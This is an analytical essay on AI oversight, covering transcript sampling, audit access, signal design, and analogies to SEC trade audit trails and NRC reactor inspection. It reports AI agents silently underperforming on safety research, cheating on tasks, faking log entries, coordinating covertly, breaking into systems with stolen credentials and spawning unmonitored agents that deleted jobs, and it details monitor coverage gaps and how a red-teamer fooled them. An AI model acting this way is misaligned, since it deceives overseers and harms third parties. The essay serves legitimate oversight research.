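The agents in the Hugging Face case did far more than anyone had asked, while agents in an experiment that Anthropic described in its August 2026 risk report did less than they were asked without saying so.

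Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to a monitor but makes a model trained on it misbehave. Safety researchers want such examples so they can build better monitors. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes how the agents shared one notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed progress mainly through the scores, the datasets and summaries.

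One agent became uneasy because the work amounted to making data better at getting past safety monitoring. It recognised that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and other agents read the entry and made the same decision.

The scores still looked normal because they measured how good each dataset was, and an agent can improve a dataset by refining an old technique. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found out why.

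A count of refusals would not have shown this, because the agents kept submitting work. Overseers would probably have seen it within a day if they had been counting the new techniques tried each day. That signal is easy to define and takes little effort to collect, but nobody had a reason to ask for it until they knew that agents might drop the inventive part of a task and keep doing the rest.

People disagree about how worrying the episode is. Anthropic was troubled that agents had held back effort on safety research and that the decision had spread from one agent to another. The blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic had asked for something with obvious harmful uses and may not want a model that agrees to such requests without hesitation. The blogger blames the process, or perhaps a lack of trust, more than the model's values, and argues that Anthropic should let its models refuse openly.

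Both sides object to the agents' silence. If the agents had refused openly on the first day, the researchers could have explained the purpose of the work, reassigned it or dropped it. The agents did at least write their reasons where people could find them. Agents that held back effort without recording why would be much harder to catch.

The case also bears on one of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk. The company says that a severe slowdown in safety research would be apparent at the project level, and that its staff remain sceptical of what models produce. Somebody noticed the slowdown within three days, which partly supports the argument, but they noticed because they had a sense of how fast the work should go. People may lose that sense as they do less of the work themselves, and Claude already writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production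 systems, according to Benzinga (2026).

### What METR saw in the withheld examples

Anthropic has an automated system that reads varying shares of its agents' transcripts, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One monitor checks all the extended reasoning from common agent programs. Another checks 25 per cent of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. After a further stage removes false alarms, staff read about 50 runs a week.

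The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. If an agent misbehaved in 20 runs in that traffic, the monitor would have about a 4 per cent chance of reading at least one of them.

In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that the monitoring did not cover all agents and could easily be disabled. It left out the details to keep them from search engines and future training data, which is a sensible precaution. But a public reader could not tell whether the weaknesses were minor or serious.

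METR was better placed to judge because one of its researchers had spent three weeks inside Anthropic in February and March, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, METR found that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do their hard thinking in written text, so monitoring the chain of thought has a large advantage over monitoring only actions.

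In October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

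An overseer that received only the rating would therefore have learned nothing from METR's review, because the rating was "low" both before and after it. The reasons for the rating matter more for the future, because good monitoring might keep the risk low as models improve, but models' abilities will not stay limited. An overseer that knew METR's reasons would press for better monitoring before the next model arrived.

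Anthropic could capture part of this in a signal by reporting what share of planted bad actions its monitors catch in each kind of traffic. This would be more informative than the share of traffic they read, since a monitor can read everything and still be easy to fool. But the planted actions would have to test for the kinds of weakness in the withheld examples, and an overseer could hardly specify those weaknesses without having seen the examples.

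Preparing for outside review can also lead a developer to find incidents it had missed. In July, Anthropic's search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests with possible internet access found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic, 2026).

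These incidents were much rarer than visits to the message board. If the first three each appeared in a single transcript, a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including any of them. A targeted search was therefore the right method, even though the first one was incomplete.

In one case, there was no transcript. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, the agent started other agents that nobody was monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletions from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. An overseer would have learned from an incident report that jobs had disappeared, but neither the overseer nor Anthropic could have established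 why.

### Which discoveries could become signals

The discoveries fall into five types, and they differ in how easily an overseer could turn them into something a developer counts.

| Type of discovery | Example | Signal that might have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid successes | At least 16 per cent of apparent successes on METR's longest tasks involved cheating | Share of sampled passes that a reader accepts as valid |
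| Stated motives | Agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer | Probably none |
| Coordination across runs | About 1,200 agents used one message board | Messages between agents that should be isolated |
| Concealment | At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries | Mismatches between transcripts and a separate log |
| Problems nobody had defined | Agents stopped looking for new techniques | New techniques tried per day, once somebody knew to ask |

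Invalid successes are the easiest to count, because a reader can compare what the agent did with what the task required. Coordination is harder to count, because a reader can see it only by comparing runs.

Concealment is hard to track by counting mismatches, because a low count could mean either that agents are honest or that they have become good at hiding. The count is therefore most useful when it rises.

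Evidence about an agent's motives comes largely from its chain of thought, which training can make less reliable. Anthropic disclosed that its grading process had accidentally had access to the chain of thought in some training runs, including 5.1 per cent of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Such access can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a higher grade. The Hugging Face transcripts are more convincing than one agent's explanation would be, because many agents gave similar reasons and acted consistently with them. For example, the agents went on investigating the scorer when they already had the flags.

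An overseer cannot list undefined problems in advance, but each one that a transcript reader finds can become a signal for the next report. Developers may then train their agents against that signal, or the agents may find another way to do less than they were asked. The overseer would have to keep reading some transcripts to learn whether either had happened.

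## The costs and limits of reading raw records

Raw transcripts can reveal problems that no agreed signal covers, but reading them is slow and expensive, and developers have reasons to restrict access. An overseer needs to know how many transcripts it must read to learn anything, who will read them, and who will set the terms.

### How many transcripts to read

Suppose a share p of an agent's runs are bad, and the overseer draws runs at random. Each draw misses the bad runs with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of drawing at least one bad run is

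1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one run in 1,000 is bad and the overseer reads 3,000, this gives 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

The reader also has to recognise bad runs. If the reader recognises only 70 per cent of them, the effective rate falls from 0.001 to 0.0007, and the chance of finding at least one bad run in 3,000 transcripts falls to about 88 per cent. To get back to 95 per cent, the reader would have to read about 4,300 transcripts.

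| Share of runs that are bad | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance if the reader recognises every bad run | If the reader recognises 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 430 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.3 million |

The total number of runs hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. An overseer looking for a fault that occurs in one run in 1,000 needs to read about 3,000 transcripts, whether the developer ran its agent a million times or a billion. Reading a random sample is therefore practical for fairly common faults, even at the largest developers, but not for very rare ones.

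If 3,000 transcripts contain nothing bad, the rate of bad runs is probably below one in 1,000, but a developer with 10 million runs could still have thousands of them. A reader who wrongly suspects 1 per cent of good runs will also raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 transcripts, alongside two or three real cases, and somebody has to investigate them all. The overseer must also sample from a complete list of runs. If the developer leaves its internal agents off that list, no sample will include them, however large it is.

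### When no single transcript looks bad

The formula assumes that a reader can recognise a bad run from its transcript alone. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve any payment above $10,000, and 20 agents each pay $9,000 to the same new supplier. Each transcript shows a routine payment below the limit. The chance of recognising the scheme from one transcript is zero, so the formula gives a zero chance of detection for any number of transcripts.

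The reader would have to compare transcripts. If one run in 1,000 belongs to such a scheme, a random sample of 3,000 has about an 80 per cent chance of containing at least two such runs. But 3,000 transcripts make about 4.5 million pairs, and a reader may not remember that two transcripts read days apart named the same supplier. If somebody thought to look for repeated names, a program that searched all the payments for them would find the scheme in minutes.

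In the Hugging Face attack, a reader could catch the agents from many of the individual transcripts, because the agents wrote openly about the message board they had found. But Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the larger projects only by tracing messages from the agents that wrote them to those that read them. Agents that divided the work more carefully and wrote less about it would be much harder to catch by sampling transcripts.

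### AI models as readers

Many of the transcripts in that investigation ran to millions of tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 2-million-token transcript has about 1.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read it. The investigators had six days for about 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, though the credits also covered analysis of the message board. Routine screening would presumably cost less, since this total includes 12 separate searches of the whole collection and many follow-up studies. OpenAI provided the credits free, so the investigators depended on the company for both the records and the means of reading them.

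The AI readers were fast but unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-looking description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

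Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that either reader had deliberately understated the deception, but they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them elsewhere. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. A model from another company might have been less biased towards the agents, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's raw records to a competitor. An open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's own computers, though the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

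When an AI reads a transcript for an overseer, the overseer receives another summary, and the AI selects what to leave out. The AI readers in this investigation produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to use much of what several of the searches found.

This kind of summary still has an advantage over a pre-agreed signal, because the overseer can go back and ask a different question. An early search for deception did not find the entries that agents had faked in their transcripts. A later search for tampering led the investigators to some of them but missed others, including those by the agent that had founded the message board. Wijk and colleagues think that a human with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors, but that people alone could not have finished in the time available.

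### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

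The original plan was for a single visit of about two days, but the investigators made three visits because the data arrived in stages.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How complete the data were |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | The full message-board record arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the attack |
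| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90 per cent of activity on the main message board |

The investigators discovered the gap when they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could find the author of only three in the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample, reached the 30 per cent estimate and collected a fuller set of transcripts. With that set, the investigators traced 93 of another 100 messages to the exact actions that had produced them.

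The investigators learned only from the extra data gathered on the third visit that agents had succeeded in faking entries. A report based on the first two visits would have missed this. Any overseer with a second record could run a similar test.

The investigators never got access to the internal research model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers, so nobody could rerun the test without the impossible tasks to see whether the agents would still have cheated.

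OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, and stated that the redactions had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so in the report.

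Critics thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow for such a large attack. Some argued that the investigation wasn't independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite the same people back. Some also said the investigators should have withdrawn publicly instead of accepting the limits.

Wijk and colleagues were more favourable, calling the exercise an excellent precedent and praising OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly. They also noted that they had taken no payment apart from the credits. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future and that this had affected their judgment during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

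The terms did not stop the investigators from contradicting OpenAI's first account of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, which is good evidence that the report was more than publicity. The restrictions on scope limited the investigation more than the redactions did, because the transcripts from those weeks could not have shown how training had led the agents to behave this way.

### The right to leave without anyone knowing

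METR's earlier review of four developers, the *Frontier Risk Report*, gave the companies less control over the final text. They had no right to approve the public report, and received a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left after a bad result, readers could not have told it from a company that never took part.

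The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR pointed out a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and the companies removed some supporting details without telling readers. METR says its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these choices. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

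METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A reader commented on the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." A legal right of access would change this, because the company could no longer end the arrangement when it disliked the findings. FDA inspectors, for example, do not need a drug company's goodwill to see trial records.

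The silent exit may still have been worth offering in a first attempt. Four competing companies took part, and some might have refused if leaving had carried a public penalty. That justification will weaken once such reviews become routine. METR tentatively planned another for late 2026 and could reduce the problem by publishing the list of participants at the start.

### Records that are incomplete or misleading

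Even an overseer with complete access may receive false or incomplete records. Agents had falsified some of the entries that Wijk and colleagues read, and restarts of the agents' computing environments had erased the records of an estimated 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the message board.

Training can also make the chain of thought misleading. If a grader rewards an agent for finishing tasks but marks it down whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the agent can earn the highest score by cheating without mentioning it. Training that rewards only clear writing creates less of a conflict, because the agent doesn't have to hide anything to do well.

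This pressure can arise by accident, as when Anthropic's graders could see the model's reasoning in 5.1 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. That percentage measures how often the reasoning could have influenced a grade, but not how much the model's reasoning changed as a result. An overseer could ask for this figure for every model and, where it was high, rely more on what the model did than on its explanations.

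### Secrets in the transcripts

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep transcripts confidential. A transcript can reveal how a company trains and runs its models, and OpenAI removed details of this kind from the Hugging Face report. It may contain a customer's medical history or unreleased software. If an agent has broken into a computer system, the transcript may also serve as instructions for repeating the attack.

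Some safeguards against misuse can hinder an investigation. OpenAI's filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests initially interfered with the AI readers' analysis of the attack. OpenAI then gave the investigators a version of the model without these filters, and they described this version as crucial to their work. An outside overseer would need the same exemption, and the developer would need to trust it with a less restricted model.

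### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American financial regulators have tried collecting raw records on an enormous scale. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database that tracks each order to buy or sell shares or options from the moment a broker receives it until it is executed or cancelled, even if it passes through several brokers and exchanges.

Regulators previously had to piece this history together from separate databases. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes that process as slow and prone to error. The SEC required the exchanges to plan a single system in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016, but the exchanges did not report the system complete until July 2024.

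The Consolidated Audit Trail cost far more to run than expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the budget first approved for 2025 was more than $248 million. Even after cost-cutting, the 2026 budget was about $156 million. One reason was that the system received 154 trillion records in 2024, while the plan had expected about 14.6 trillion a year.

The cost per record was lower than planned. The original estimates work out at about $3.80 per million records, while the 2025 budget divided by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60. An AI overseer that collected every transcript could likewise see its total storage costs rise even as storage got cheaper, if the number of runs grew faster than prices fell.

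Privacy caused a second dispute. The original plan called for customers' social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers, but in March 2020 the SEC allowed the exchanges to leave these out. That August, the SEC (2020) proposed removing sensitive personal data from the plan's requirements and strengthening security. In 2025 it dropped the requirement for names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the customer data they had already collected.

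Each customer still has a code that links their trades across brokers. Regulators have standing access to the trades, and a regulator with a specific reason can study all those under one code, then ask the broker for the customer's name.

The American Securities Association, an industry group that includes brokers, also wants the codes abolished, because they create a searchable history of each person's trading. As Randall reports in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (2026), the system must be able to handle at least 3,000 users at once, and the association considers a leak inevitable. It cites an SEC employee who opened a confidential investigation file from home without permission and let her adult son look at it, after which he posted a screenshot on X. The case shows how an insider can defeat security aimed at hackers, but it is not evidence of a flaw in the audit trail,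 because the file was in a different database.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking direct control of the system and funding it with money from Congress instead of the industry. The plan aims to cut annual costs by more than $100 million, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). The SEC would take over from 29 exchanges and associations, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026). Brokers would keep reporting substantially the same trading data, so the SEC still wants to keep the raw records after years of overspending and several lawsuits.

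An AI overseer could also separate conduct from identity, but with more difficulty. A market order has fixed fields for the price, quantity and time, so a program can leave out the name and lose nothing about the trade. In a transcript, a customer might mention their employer, illness and town while asking for help with a letter. Removing the customer's name would not make them anonymous, and removing these details as well might make the agent's actions impossible to understand.

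### On-site, remote and redacted access

On-site reading keeps the records in the developer's building, which the Illinois audit law allows developers to require. This protects the developer most, but makes it hard for investigators to check their work afterwards. Wijk and colleagues added one story to their report after leaving OpenAI, and could not confirm whether the agent in it had gone through with a risky experiment. They also lost track of which agent had written one passage they quoted.

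With secure remote access, the overseer's staff log in to a system that lets them search transcripts and run programs on them but not download them. They can return to a doubtful passage weeks later, and more specialists can take part. The system can record every search, which helps identify anyone who looks at files without a reason. But it can't stop someone from photographing the screen, and the SEC employee's son saw the confidential file on a laptop at home. An overseer could reduce these risks by allowing access only from its own supervised offices.

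Redacted samples are easier to share, because the developer removes names, passwords and trade secrets before the overseer sees them. But the developer may remove evidence along with the secrets. If an agent used a password it had not been given, blanking out the password would hide the misconduct. Replacing it with a label such as "administrator's password" would preserve the evidence.

If the overseer draws the sample before the developer starts redacting, the developer can't replace an awkward transcript with a cleaner one. The overseer can then send someone to the developer's office to compare a few redacted transcripts with the originals.

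## How an AI oversight body should choose its signals

Even with good access, an overseer can read only a small share of a developer's transcripts, so it needs figures to decide where to look. It could choose and protect those figures with the steps below. No regulator appears to have tried the whole procedure on AI developers, and some steps have much better support than others.

| Step | What supports it |
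|---|---|
| List the overseer's decisions, then the failures that would change them | Theory: which of two summaries is better often depends on the decision |
| Test each candidate signal on past incidents | Judgement |
| Ask people to game it | Mostly judgement, though a METR researcher exposed weak monitors at Anthropic in a similar exercise |
| Fix the definition, denominator, coverage and code | Evidence from JPMorgan's risk model and from switched outcomes in drug trials |
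| Keep the raw records | Evidence from Study 329 and from Anthropic's contractor platforms |
| Read a random sample | Mathematics, provided readers recognise a bad run |
| Agree on triggers for opening more records | Practice in drug and nuclear regulation |
| Plant test cases | Judgement, borrowed from other fields |
| Keep a channel open for unlisted concerns | A few cases, including the outside tip about Anthropic's contractors |
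| Set a date for revision | Judgement |
| Announce some checks and draw others by lot | Theory, under strong assumptions |

### Decisions and failures

An overseer should begin by listing its powers. Suppose an agency oversees developers of coding agents and can ask questions, send inspectors, restrict what an agent may access, or suspend the agent. For each power, its staff write down the failures that would make them use it. They might suspend an agent that hid its actions from a monitor, but only ask questions about one that kept trying to open locked folders.

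Such a list makes it easier to turn down figures that are interesting but wouldn't affect the agency's decisions. If the agency would act the same way whether AI wrote 60 or 90 per cent of a developer's code, it doesn't need to know the percentage. But the percentage might be very important to a body with the power to limit how fast AI takes over AI research.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose signals that would suit a body of the latter kind. They want to know how much AI research is now done by AI systems and whether human oversight is keeping up. Their candidates include how researchers spend their time, which permissions AI systems hold, how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert their developers' control. They consider data on permissions among the easiest to collect and data on subversion incidents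 somewhat harder. Studies that look back at how well oversight worked take the most effort. An agency that collected only the easy figures would know agents' permissions without learning what the agents did.

Chan and colleagues also argue that no single metric is enough. For example, they would be concerned if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects.

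The list should also include failures of the reporting itself. Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors for eleven months, and a list limited to model behaviour would not have covered this.

### Testing signals on past incidents

The agency can then test each candidate on transcripts of known incidents and on logs from ordinary weeks. It calculates the signal as if developers had been reporting it at the time, and notes whether it would have moved and how early. These results are invented:

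| Candidate signal | Incidents in which it moved | Typical delay after the first bad action | Ordinary weeks in which it moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer complaints | 6 of 10 | 9 days | 2 of 100 |
| Runs flagged by the monitor | 5 of 10 | 2 days | 10 of 100 |
| Connections to systems the task did not need | 7 of 10 | None | 15 of 100 |

Connections look like the best single signal, although they would raise a false alarm in about eight weeks of the year. If the agency has room for a second signal, it should check which incidents each one caught. Suppose the monitor's five incidents were all among the seven that connections caught, while complaints caught two that connections missed. Adding complaints would raise the total to nine incidents, while adding monitor flags would leave it at seven. Complaints would therefore be the best addition, even though they are the slowest signal.

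A count of messages between isolated agents could have given about two months' warning of the Hugging Face attack, but such a signal is easy to name afterwards. Hindsight is the main weakness of these tests, because an agency can nearly always write a definition that fits ten incidents it has already studied. It should write its definitions from, say, six incidents and test them on the other four. Even then, a signal that detects only half of all incidents would catch all four about one time in 16. An archive also contains only incidents that somebody noticed, so testing on it favours signals that detect conspicuous failures. METR's public catalogue of 44 incidents is a useful start, but developers hold most of the full transcripts, and an agency would probably need a legal right to them.

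### Gaming the signal and fixing its definition

Before it adopts a signal, the agency should ask both the developer's staff and outsiders to try to improve the figure without making the agents any safer. Staff know which runs would be easy to relabel, and outsiders have no reason to protect the company. The agency could pay for each method that works and let staff submit theirs anonymously. It should also measure how far each trick moves the figure, because it can't prevent them all. A trick that cuts the reported rate by two-thirds needs a rule against it, but one that cuts it by 2 per cent may not.

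The agency can then write a definition that closes the largest loopholes. It might define an unauthorised action as one that reads, changes, copies or deletes something beyond what the agent's instructions and permissions allow, whether or not it causes damage. A few worked examples should settle borderline cases, such as an agent that tries once to open a locked folder and gives up.

The denominator should measure the opportunities for something to go wrong. American nuclear plants report unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, about 80 per cent of a year, so a plant can't look safe by standing idle. For AI agents, counting actions taken with tools would probably be better than counting runs, because a developer couldn't lower the rate by splitting one task into 40 runs. The developer could still lower it by adding trivial actions, so the agency should ask for separate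 rates for coding, office work and internal research.

The definition should name every system it covers, including internal ones, and the developer should take total traffic from billing or computing records.

The developer should also hand over the program that calculates the figure. The overseer can rerun it on the same logs, at the developer's offices if necessary, and catch arithmetic mistakes and undisclosed exclusions. METR (2026) found a small mistake in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, whose summary of a staff survey about the use of its models counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's sample size, and one answer matters more in a small survey. Rerunning the program would not reveal missing logs.

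### Records and checks behind the figure

The developer has to keep its raw records long enough for somebody to discover a problem. If Anthropic had deleted its contractors' transcripts after six months, it would have lost much of the evidence about its eleven-month gap. Two years seems a reasonable minimum, but that is a guess, and longer storage increases the risk to customers' privacy.

The developer can send the overseer a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, a short code calculated from the logs that would almost certainly change if anyone later edited them. The hash reveals nothing about what the logs contain. It can't expose an entry that an agent faked before the developer calculated the hash, so the developer also needs a second log that agents can't reach.

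The overseer should draw its own random sample from a complete list of runs. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a sample of about 3,000 transcripts has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad run.

Triggered access works best if the two sides settle its terms before anything goes wrong, including which records the overseer can open, how soon, and how many people can read them. In July 2026 METR published an outline of the questions that outside investigators should answer after agents act against human intent, and the access they might need. The triggers should also include events that aren't bad news in themselves, such as a late report, a new classifier or a drop in the share of traffic covered.

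Planted test cases show whether bad news reaches the overseer. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. An AI oversight body could similarly arrange for harmless runs, each containing an obvious unauthorised action, to pass through the developer's systems without telling the staff who compile the report. If it plants 20 runs and 14 turn up in the developer's count, the reporting channel catches roughly 70 per cent of similar cases. A developer that reported 12 real events would then probably have had about 17. If all 20 turn up, the overseer can be fairly confident that the channel catches at least 86 per cent.

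The planted runs have to cover every kind of traffic. One planted run a month on Anthropic's contractor platforms would probably have exposed the gap almost immediately. But planted runs test the channel only for failures that somebody thought to plant, so the overseer also needs a way for employees, contractors and customers to report other problems.

Finally, the agency should revise its signals on a fixed schedule. Every six months might suit agents that change as quickly as today's, although no study has established the best interval. At each revision, staff can drop signals that have never affected a decision and add new ones based on the transcripts they have read. They should run the old and new definitions side by side for a while.

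### Which signals to announce

Lazear's comparison of exams and speeding suggests that announced checks work better when penalties are too small for thinly spread secret checks to deter anyone. An agency with moderate fines should therefore publish a few core signals, their thresholds and what will happen when a developer crosses them.

The oversight body can keep other details secret until the quarter is over, such as which runs it will read and where it has planted test cases. It could also publish a longer list of extra checks and pick a few at random each quarter. If it picks three of 20, each check has about a 48 per cent chance of being picked at least once in a year.

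Publishing definitions is more complicated for AI, because models may learn them from their training data. Anthropic left details of its monitoring weaknesses out of its public risk report partly for this reason. An agency could publish what it counts as misconduct but keep its planted cases and detection code confidential.

Some figures may also be too commercially sensitive to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect these confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect the companies but could hide a problem at one of them. If four developers have a rate of 10 and a fifth has a rate of 110, the average is 30. The agency would need each developer's figures to find the one with the problem.

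### Checking a report of 12 events in a million runs

Suppose a developer reports 12 unauthorised actions in a million runs. The overseer draws 3,000 runs at random, reads them and finds three. All these figures are invented. If the reported rate were right, the overseer should expect

3,000 × 12 / 1,000,000 = 0.036 events

The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the chance of finding three or more:

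1 − e⁻⁰·⁰³⁶ × (1 + 0.036 + 0.036²/2) ≈ 0.0000076

This is about 8 in a million. The sample's estimate is 1,000 events per million runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 200 to 2,900. Even the lower end is about 17 times the reported rate.

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation, but the result doesn't prove that the developer lied. An accurate report would lead to such a sample eight times in a million, but that is not the probability that this report is accurate. Mismatched definitions could also explain the difference, and they are far more common than eight in a million. The overseer should find out why the two counts differ before it accuses anyone.

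A second reader should look at the three runs, mixed with ordinary ones so that the reader doesn't know which are suspect. A reader who wrongly flags just one good run in 1,000 would produce three false alarms in a sample of this size. The overseer should also check whether the three runs are independent. If they all came from one faulty task on the same afternoon, they aren't, and the calculation exaggerates how surprising they are.

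The overseer can then ask whether the developer's 12 included these three runs. If it included all three, the developer's count may well be right, and the sampling is more likely to be at fault. For example, the overseer might have drawn from a list that left out most of the ordinary runs.

If the developer had counted none of them, the overseer should apply the developer's written definition to each. Perhaps the developer counts only actions that cause damage, and these caused none. Both counts would then be correct, and the definition would need to change. If the runs do meet the definition, the overseer should be able to tell from the logs whether the monitor missed them or staff saw them and left them out. Only the last possibility suggests dishonesty, and even that could be a mistake.

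The overseer should decide beforehand how many events will trigger an investigation.

| Events found in 3,000 runs | Chance of at least this many if the report is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.0008% |

An overseer that checks ten signals at each of five developers makes 50 such checks. Even if every report were right and every rate were this low, the overseer would find a single event in about two of those checks. A single event might therefore justify a question, but two events in the same check would be a better trigger for a full investigation.

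A clean sample is much less informative. The overseer would find nothing 96.5 per cent of the time if the report were right, and about 70 per cent of the time if the true rate were ten times higher. So the check is good at detecting a figure that is wrong by a factor of 100, but it can't confirm that a low figure is right.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, has combined reported signals with inspection since 2000. NRC's *ROP Framework* describes this system, the Reactor Oversight Process. Every three months, each plant's operator calculates and reports performance indicators, including unplanned shutdowns, safety system failures, cooling water leaks and performance in emergency drills.

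Each indicator gets a colour based on fixed thresholds. Green means performance is within the expected range, and white, yellow and red mark increasingly serious departures from it. Inspectors' findings get colours too. The NRC puts both into a table called the action matrix, which has five levels of response. A plant whose performance slips gets extra meetings and inspections at first, and one that declines seriously can lose its licence.

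Inspectors examine areas that the indicators miss or cover only partly, check that operators have reported their indicators accurately, and review how well each plant finds and fixes its own problems. Some inspectors are stationed permanently at each plant. Even a plant with all-green results gets thousands of hours of baseline inspection per reactor, according to GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants*.

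The rules also protect the flow of information. Under the previous system, the NRC often issued fines long after a violation, and the fines were much smaller than the cost of repairs. It now generally reserves fines for offences such as wilfully misreporting information or punishing workers who raise safety concerns. It publishes most indicators but withholds those on security because they could help an attacker.

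The NRC reviews its oversight process as well as the plants. *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Program* (NRC, 2022) sets out regular checks on whether the process is meeting its goals. Another manual chapter records the reasons for each significant design decision (NRC, 2024). An AI oversight body could copy both practices. Staff can revise a threshold more sensibly if they know why their predecessors chose it.

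The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has often criticised the NRC, sees clear improvements over the previous system. That system rated each reactor about once every two years, and the group's *Reactor Oversight Process* argues that quarterly ratings catch a decline earlier. The action matrix also obliges the NRC to respond, whereas the old system required little beyond observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the old system's last ten years on a watch list.

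But the indicators have missed at least one very serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant's indicators had been green. One of them compared leaks of cooling water with a legal limit, which was far higher than the small leak that did the damage. The inspectors stationed at the plant had also missed the corrosion, so having them permanently on site did not make up for a threshold that was set too high.

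Good results are also hard to interpret. Of the 93 reactors rated for 2022, 87 were in the top category, according to GlobalSpec, and the other six had only one or two problems of low safety significance. The ratings alone don't show whether American plants are very well run or the thresholds are too easy to meet.

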